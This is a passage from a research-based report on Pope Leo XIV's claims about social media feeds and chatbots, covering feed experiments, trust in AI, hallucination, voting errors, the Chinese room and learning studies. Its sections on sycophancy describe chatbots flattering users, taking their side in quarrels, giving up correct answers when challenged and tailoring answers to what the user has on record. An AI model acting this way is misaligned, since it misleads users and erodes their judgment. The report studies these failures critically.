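To test news knowledge, the researchers showed participants five recent political headlines, some of them altered to be false, and asked which events had really happened. To measure empathy, they asked how far participants agreed with two statements, one of which was that they found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. Averaged across the five rankings, knowledge changed by −0.024 SD and empathy by 0.012 SD, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Even Add News, which inserted posts from reliable outlets, did not make people better informed.

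Other studies give Leo little more support. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge among people on chronological feeds. In a related Facebook experiment described by Iyer, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. The participants saw much less news from untrustworthy sources but showed signs of knowing less about the news. People who left Facebook in 2018 also knew less about current events. Even if social media dulls people's thinking, it seems to keep them somewhat informed.

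These are weak measures of what Leo is describing. A person can recognize every headline of the month and still accept any argument from their own side. The empathy questions measure something closer to listening, but they rely on people to judge themselves, and those who try hardest to understand an opponent may be the most aware of how difficult it is. The new rankings raised general trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which might make people more willing to listen.

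The experiments also tested whether a better feed improves these abilities within a few months, whereas Leo claims that existing feeds have weakened them. A loss that built up over ten years might not reverse in four months. Researchers could test his claim more directly by assigning people to different feeds and then asking them to summarize an opponent's argument fairly, or to find the flaw in an argument from their own side.

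### "Abundant evidence"

Leo uses the phrase "abundant evidence" for his claim about quick emotions, and it would be wrong to extend it to polarization. When the message came out in January 2026, the largest experiments on feeds, from the Facebook project, had found no effect on polarization, while Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of about two degrees after a week. Gauthier and colleagues published another null result for affective polarization in February, and the five-ranking experiment, published in March, found a small positive effect.

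Research on polarization was abundant by the time of Leo's message, but the findings conflicted, and almost all of the best studies came from one country. His claim that feeds "increase" polarization is also stronger than the results support. The experiments on hostile posts would support the weaker claim that feeds "can" increase it.

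## Why do people treat a chatbot as an all-knowing friend, and how far can it be trusted?

Pope Leo XIV describes people who rely on AI as a "friend", a source of all knowledge, an archive of every memory or an "oracle". Each description matches some aspect of how chatbots work. Many people now consult chatbots, though surveys don't suggest that most do so blindly.

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them daily. People used chatbots to search for information (42%), get medical advice (20%), get news (13%), and find emotional support (10%) or companionship (4%). More people, 60%, read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

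Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* describes an analysis by OpenAI and Harvard of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, such as a workout plan or tutoring. Roughly half of all messages therefore asked for facts or advice.

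News is a smaller use of chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets got news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Only 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 44% of chatbot users. However, a general question about trust doesn't show whether someone checks a particular answer before acting on it.

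### The friend who agrees

A chatbot is always available, never loses patience and responds directly to what the user writes. It also tends to agree, largely because of how companies train it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it write responses, which are then scored, and they adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can be based partly on human judgments, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the research that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

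In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the new version ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began the rollback on 28 April, four days after the release began. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all got the same default personality.

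A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. Facebook could have made the same mistake with the ranking change that raised activity for a month but lowered it over two years. In both cases, people's first reactions were a poor guide to what was good for them. Leo blames engagement metrics only for the effects of social media feeds, but the thumbs-up ratings that users give chatbots are similar to likes.

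Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models, on average, told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit votes are an imperfect moral standard, but a chatbot that sides with the user in half of such cases is a poor judge of the user's quarrels.

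They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that didn't simply take their side. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were two to three times as large when 804 other people read about invented quarrels, so studies of hypothetical cases may exaggerate the problem. People also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. But because the experiment compared two chatbots, it doesn't show that people would have done better by asking their best friend, who might also have taken their side.

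A longer study suggests that the habit can grow. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to want personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Given a choice of styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. This is close to Leo's picture of a machine taking a friend's place.

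Models can also abandon correct factual answers when users disagree. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented tests of up to 33 models in 13 languages (allAfrica, *AI Gets Climate Science Right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions about climate science correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). In one experiment, researchers kept disagreeing with correct answers, and all 15 models they tested eventually adopted some of the errors put to them. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean every model changed every answer.

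A single leading question does much less damage. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that when six models were given disputed claims about American elections in June 2026, none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The researchers asked each question once, in a fresh conversation, and warn that a longer exchange could pull a model toward the user's view. So the people most at risk may be those who argue until the chatbot agrees, not "unquestioning" users.

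### A source of all knowledge

An LLM can write equally fluently about tax law, Ottoman history and a rash on someone's arm. People often hesitate when they don't know something, but a model's wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. Training may worsen this problem, because human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

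Researchers call a model's plausible but false output a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces chatbots' factual errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns patterns from a huge amount of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a date can only guess it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how many similar facts don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains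 no errors.

The second stage should teach models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a developer who wants high scores will train the model to guess. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

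Hallucinations may never disappear entirely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a mathematical proof that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input. But a chatbot that is honest about its limits is still possible, because a model can decline to answer instead of stating a falsehood, and there is evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of difficult factual questions, scores models the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. It adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones, and doesn't penalize refusals. In autumn 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but its net score was only 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54. That score and its published hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly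 and less than 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Someone who accepted every answer would therefore have been misled much more often by Claude, even though it answered more questions correctly.

Another version, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This means it gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, to 4% of the questions it failed to get right, not to 4% of all questions. Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

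### Errors about news and voting

Chatbots do worse in tests of everyday questions than on exams, and most people don't ask them exam questions. In the June 2026 study of American elections, 12% of answers in English to ordinary voters' questions were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The study covered ten states, chosen partly because their rules had changed recently, so its questions were harder than average.

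A separate study in October found a similar rate. Of seven chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong or out of date on one in three voting questions and ChatGPT on one in ten, though the companies behind them disputed parts of the findings. Results also varied by chatbot in June, when GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's model 61%. The average across all six models in June was 71% in English but 55% in Spanish.

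Other tests have found higher rates, partly because they count errors differently. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May 2026, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, counting even a small mistake in a long answer. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in many cases the chatbots gave biased or inaccurate information with misleading confidence. The EBU (2025), the European association of public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers about the news, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

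Chatbots do better on well-known falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots handled them surprisingly well. The AI summaries above search results called for more caution, depending on the product. This is a concern because many more people read those summaries than get news from a chatbot.

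The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found the same contrast. In its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, none of the models repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated facts as current or ignored differences between the four nations of the UK. In a separate trial of claims that had just begun to circulate online, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. For instance, most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Chatbots seem least reliable just after a rule changes or a story breaks, when people are most likely to ask about it.

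### An archive of every memory

Leo's "archive of every memory" could mean humanity's memory or the user's own. An LLM is a poor archive of humanity's memory because, without a search tool, it has no original documents to retrieve. It writes each answer anew, using billions of numbers adjusted during training. This works well for the date of the French Revolution, which appears in countless texts, but badly for a date that appears in only one text. Many chatbots now search the web first, which helps if the pages they find are accurate and current.

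Some chatbots save notes about a user, such as their job, diet or worries, and some also search earlier conversations. When the user asks something new, the software adds the relevant notes to the text the model receives. The model itself doesn't change, but its answer can mention the user's daughter or a bad week at work. People usually expect that only from someone who knows them, so memory makes the "friend" more convincing. It also means that people with a medical condition don't have to explain it every time they ask about dinner.

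The same notes can help a chatbot guess what a person wants to hear. OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that the campaign group Global Witness tested X's Grok with users who appeared to hold different views. Grok gave climate-denial material to a user who seemed hostile to science, and answers varied widely depending on what a chatbot had on record about the user. Only the user sees these answers, unlike public posts on a feed, so nobody is likely to correct them.

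Researchers usually start each conversation from scratch in standard accuracy tests, so a chatbot could score well and still slant its answers for someone it has two years of notes on. Leo describes something similar later in his message, when he writes about AI systems that "catalog our thoughts".

### One answer from the oracle

A search engine's list of links shows the user that there are several sources, and sometimes that they disagree, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer in one voice. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* quotes researchers who studied four chatbots' advice on nine environmental problems and called this way of presenting information "oracular". The chatbots consistently proposed modest reforms over radical ones and played down the role of businesses and investors. Even if each proposal was sensible,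 a user could come away with a narrow idea of the options.

Unlike an all-knowing friend, a chatbot may also give different answers to the same question on different days. When Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, some answers changed although the facts had not. Someone who asks only once won't notice this inconsistency, which arises partly because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness.

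Some people value chatbots for seeming all-knowing. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they use chatbots for news, 35% said they liked the sense that they could get an answer to any question. A third of users asked chatbots to judge whether a news source was reliable.

The same survey also gives a reason to doubt that users are "unquestioning". In those countries, only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original source. That suggests around four in ten users do so regularly, if their own accounts are accurate. People who clicked through from AI answers were also more likely to be checking whether the news was true than those who clicked through from search engines or social media.

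### Syntax and semantics

Leo worries that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to tell syntax (form) from semantics (meaning). The philosopher John Searle, whom Leo doesn't cite, made this distinction central to debates about AI with his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the symbols it gives and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, because it manipulates symbols by their form. Since he could follow all the rules without understanding Chinese, he concluded that following rules isn't enough for understanding.

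Critics offered several replies, and Searle answered the main ones in the same paper:

- **The systems reply** holds that Searle is only one part of the room. The whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still understand nothing. His critics think he would then contain a second system that does understand, much as a person's brain does things they aren't aware of.
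- **The robot reply** holds that symbols would gain meaning if the computer had cameras and limbs that connected them to real things. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room.
- **The brain simulator reply** asks about a program that copies, neuron by neuron, the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered that a simulated brain need not have the powers of a real one, as a simulated storm makes nothing wet.
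- **The other minds reply** points out that people judge one another's understanding by behavior, so they should judge machines in the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, and not how anyone detects it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether machines can understand because they disagree about what understanding is. If it consists in what a system can do, a sufficiently capable machine has it, but if it requires something more, such as conscious experience or a biological brain, good conversation can't prove it. LLMs have made the question more pressing but haven't settled it. Nobody writes their rules by hand. Many of them also process images, which gives some support to the robot reply, the argument that a machine could understand symbols if it were connected to the world through sensors, though Searle would presumably have said that the images are just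 more symbols.

Pope Leo says that AI simulates "wisdom and knowledge, consciousness and responsibility, empathy and friendship". If a chatbot only arranges words, it doesn't care about the user and can't take responsibility for its advice. This objection to treating it as a friend would apply even if the advice were excellent.

Searle's argument is much less useful against the idea that a chatbot is a "source of all knowledge". The answers from his Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument gives no reason to expect errors. Leo's concern about users doesn't depend on Searle either, because people can mistake a well-formed sentence for a true one whether or not the machine that wrote it understands it.

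### "Statistical compilations" that prove theorems

Leo calls AI output "artificial statistical compilations" and later writes that systems which present probability as knowledge offer, "at best", "approximations of the truth". Events in mathematics during 2026 have made both descriptions look dated.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A compilation gathers what people have already written, but no one had written this proof, and a correct proof is not an approximation of the truth. "Statistical" is still a fair description of how such a system works, but "compilation" does not accurately describe what it can produce.

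OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones. A hallucinated step would fail the check, so people needn't trust the model that wrote the proof, though they still have to confirm that the Lean version states the problem they meant to solve. AI also produced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* in November that the proof had passed Lean's checks and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

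These results are impressive, but they don't show that the same systems deserve unquestioning trust elsewhere. The mathematicians relied on one of the most capable systems ever built, and they checked its work. No program can check advice about whether to leave a job or forgive a brother. A voting deadline is easy to verify, but the user still has to open the election office's website.

### When every answer is true

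As new models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones can become harder to catch. Someone who asks ten questions a day of a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten will meet an error about once a day, and will probably learn to be careful. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, they will meet an error about every three months and may have stopped checking. Greater accuracy would still weaken a case against trusting AI that rested only on its mistakes. It might even reverse that case, since people often trust doctors and maps without checking them and are usually right to.

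A chatbot can also mislead people by presenting true but selective information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this could happen even to a perfectly logical user. Suppose someone is trying to find a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. The real rule is "any rising numbers", but they suspect it is "even numbers that go up by two". They ask a chatbot for examples, and it gives three that match their guess: 8, 10, 12; 20, 22, 24; and 4, 6, 8. These are all true examples of the real rule, but they don't show the user that the guess is wrong.

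The user assumes that the examples are a fair sample. If each would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, the three together multiply the narrow rule's odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A user who began with odds of 100 to 1 against the narrow rule would now consider it a 10 to 1 favorite. But the examples should not have changed the odds, because the chatbot picked them to match the user's guess and would have offered the same ones whether the guess was right or wrong.

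The researchers also ran an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, with no instruction to flatter them, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.43). Another group saw numbers drawn at random from the real rule. These sometimes contradicted their expectations, giving them a chance to notice that their guess was wrong.

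Better accuracy won't fix this, because all the sycophantic examples would have passed a factual test. Users can partly protect themselves by asking for the strongest evidence against their own view, but they will only think to ask if they already suspect they might be wrong.

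## Does relying on AI weaken people's thinking?

Pope Leo XIV claims that relying on AI can erode people's ability to think. This could be true even if chatbots never made mistakes, because people might still become worse at finding answers themselves. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot. People do this constantly and mostly benefit, for example when they use a shopping list instead of memorizing what to buy.

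Researchers who study offloading thinking to AI measure the quality of the work people do with it, what they can do without it afterward, and how much effort they put into the work and into checking its answers while using it. Leo worries about people's ability and effort, but much of the good news about AI in schools and offices is about the quality of work done with it.

A pupil's work can improve while their ability falls. Doing a page of equations produces answers, but it also gives the pupil practice in choosing a method, recalling last week's lesson, and making and finding mistakes. A chatbot can supply better answers than the pupil would have and remove most of that practice. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) compares this to cramming, which can bring a good mark but little lasting knowledge. It criticizes a meta-analysis (a study that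 pools the results of others) for confusing performance with learning. The meta-analysis covered 69 studies and set out to measure "student learning", but it reported a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance".

Only some studies can show that AI caused a change in people's thinking. When researchers decide at random who gets a chatbot, the groups should be alike in other ways, so the chatbot probably explains any later difference. A survey might find that heavy users think less critically, but that could be because people who dislike mental effort use AI more.

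### Tests without the chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some without AI. The tutor gave hints without revealing the answer, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Practice grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than without AI.

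The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who never had a chatbot. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but Bastani and colleagues do not report that the large advantage its users had during practice carried over to the exam.

Adults can also learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. The tasks used a library, or package of ready-made code, that was unfamiliar to them. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

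The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Programmers need the same skills to catch an AI's mistakes. With only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. But Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

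Even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

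That comparison was flawed. The researchers tried to exclude people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but some of them could have stayed in the AI group by copying answers. The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone a short test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so some people may have given up because they were annoyed at losing the help.

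None of these experiments shows people losing an ability they already had. The Turkish students and the programmers learned less than they would have without AI, and the adults doing fractions missed about ten minutes of practice that the control group got. Leo's message uses the word "erode", which suggests the loss of an existing ability, and that is harder to demonstrate than a missed chance to learn.

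### Trials that found no harm

Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked on a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions came immediately afterward and were about the same problem, so the result doesn't show that anyone gained a lasting skill.

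*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares experiments from 2023 to 2026 that ended with an unaided test. In one, with 275 people learning to code, those given either of two AI tools did better on an exercise but scored about the same as the control group on a supervised test (within 0.07 SD). In another, unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 SD, while restricted access raised them by 0.13 SD, which was indistinguishable from no effect. This second result counts against concluding from the Turkish study that chatbots help only when they withhold answers.

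*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an older experiment with 274 people, found that those who received math help written by ChatGPT made learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. People can therefore learn from reading a chatbot's explanations.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming education and found an average gain of 0.14 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be anywhere from a small loss to a nearly medium-sized gain. In some of the studies, students could use the AI during the test, which made a critical difference to the results. The average therefore reflects both students' own ability and the quality of their AI-assisted work.

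### Do people check the answers?

People can offload part of a task without giving up their judgment, as when they use a calculator for the sums in a tax return. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish this from "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. An example would be giving a chatbot all one's receipts and signing the return it produces without checking it.

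In three experiments, Shaw and Nave asked 1,372 people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others.

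In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People who could consult one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when it was wrong they followed it four times out of five. Having the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although roughly half its answers were wrong.

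The four-out-of-five figure overstates how much judgment people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, so some participants would have made the same mistakes anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It was smaller than the gain from correct answers, so people averaged about 51% with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, which is better than they did alone. If they had trusted it equally whatever its accuracy, the point at which it stopped helping would be:

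31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5) × share of right answers = 45.8

share of right answers = 14.3 ÷ 39.5 = 0.36

A chatbot would therefore have improved people's scores on these questions if it was right more than about 36% of the time. This is a good reason to consult one when only the answer matters. It doesn't address Leo's concern, since people who accept an answer without thinking get no practice, even if the answer is correct.

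People can be more careful when they have incentives and feedback. In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. The money may have made them try harder, but the feedback showed them that the chatbot was unreliable, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such prompt corrections.

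A survey of office workers suggests something similar. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who work mainly with information and collected 936 examples of their AI use. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted toward verifying AI output, fitting it into the work and overseeing the task. A manager who now checks reports instead of writing them may be thinking just as hard.

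The survey can't show whether confidence in AI makes people less critical. It also measured what workers said about their thinking rather than how well they thought, and such answers can miss a lot. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, standard multiple-choice questions didn't reveal that students had surrendered their judgment to AI. The researchers learned this only when students described the experience and its emotional toll in their own words.

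### *Your Brain on ChatGPT*

The idea that AI harms the brain itself comes in large part from a small study. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with an LLM, a search engine or no tools. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Over three sessions, LLM users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

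Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the LLM wrote without it and those who had written without tools used it. The former LLM users showed reduced connectivity in some frequency ranges. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to a programmer's 1992 description of the later consequences of shipping unfinished code.

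In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues praise the study's data but question its conclusions. They estimate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining clearly how it chose them or allowed for chance findings. It also counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.

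Even if the differences in connectivity are real, Stanković and colleagues point out that they could reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or low motivation. LLM users' trouble quoting their essays is also ambiguous, since people may not remember sentences that an LLM wrote for them. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no tools, which counts against the idea that every kind of delegation harms thinking later.

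The brain recordings add little to the case against AI. They show the brain doing less work when people use AI, but legs also do less work on a bus than on a walk, and that doesn't mean the bus damages them. Tests of what people can do afterward are better evidence of harm, and the trials by Bastani and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin provide such evidence.

### Asking for answers or for hints

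How people use a chatbot seems to matter more than whether they use one. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. They also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints or clarification.

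People chose how to use the chatbot, though, so these differences could partly reflect existing differences between them. Participants who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group, although both groups had worked without help. All the groups had done about equally well on the easy test beforehand, but those who ignored the chatbot were probably more able or more determined in ways the test didn't detect.

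Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their programmers and found six patterns of use.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
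| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people had again chosen for themselves. But the two best scores came from people who let the AI write their code and then worked to understand it. The worst came from people who had the AI do plenty of checking for them. Checking an answer afterward probably builds understanding only if people do some of it themselves.

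Less evidence supports the common advice to attempt a task before asking AI. In the essay study, people who had written unaided for three sessions showed better recall when they then used the LLM. However, they were returning to familiar topics, and only 18 people took part in that session. The students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* described other ways of staying in control, such as having the AI work in small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote any code, and asking it to explain the result. These habits are sensible, but the study did not test whether they improve learning.

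Designers can also build such habits into a chatbot. The math tutor in Turkey is the best evidence for this, because the researchers assigned it at random. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it withheld ready-made answers and prompted them to reflect on their strategies. The 0.34 SD gain from unrestricted tutoring shows that such limits aren't always necessary, perhaps because some students ask for explanations on their own.

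Experience alone may not teach people to use AI well. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 science and technology students, those who were more senior or had more experience with AI did not use it more reflectively. Final-year students still have deadlines, which give them a reason to ask AI for the answer.

### Writing, calculators and search engines

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful, because they would stop exercising their memories. People later worried that calculators would ruin arithmetic skills and search engines would ruin memory. A skeptic could say that Leo is repeating an old mistake.

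The earlier fears were partly right. Few people now can recite a long poem, and many adults would struggle with long division. But most people decided they could do without these skills, and they had more time to learn others. If the same happens with AI, lower scores on unaided tests may not matter much. The skeptic could add that such tests measure how people cope in a situation they will seldom face.

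The comparison is weaker when a person hands over the whole problem. A calculator multiplies two numbers, but the user has to decide which numbers to multiply and whether the result makes sense. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies the solution back. The student skips choosing a method and judging the answer, which are the parts that teach mathematical reasoning. The paper also asserts that calculators and search engines did not cause a comparable loss of knowledge, but it does not test this.

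People also still need to judge what AI produces. Someone who can't do long division can trust a calculator because it is almost never wrong, but a chatbot can be wrong or flattering. A lawyer who reviews a contract drafted by a chatbot relies on knowledge that lawyers have usually gained by drafting contracts. If beginners no longer do that work, fewer people may eventually be able to supervise AI. More reliable AI would reduce this problem, but people would still need to decide whether a contract serves the client's interests.

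Chatbots differ from older tools only in degree. People can use a chatbot as narrowly as a calculator, to check a date or convert a recipe, and students copied essays from websites without understanding them long before ChatGPT. But AI makes it much easier to hand over an entire task, including one that nobody has done before, so more people are likely to do it.

### "In the long run"

Most of the experiments can't test Leo's warning about people's skills "in the long run", because they lasted less than an hour. The Turkish trial covered a single semester and the essay study four months.

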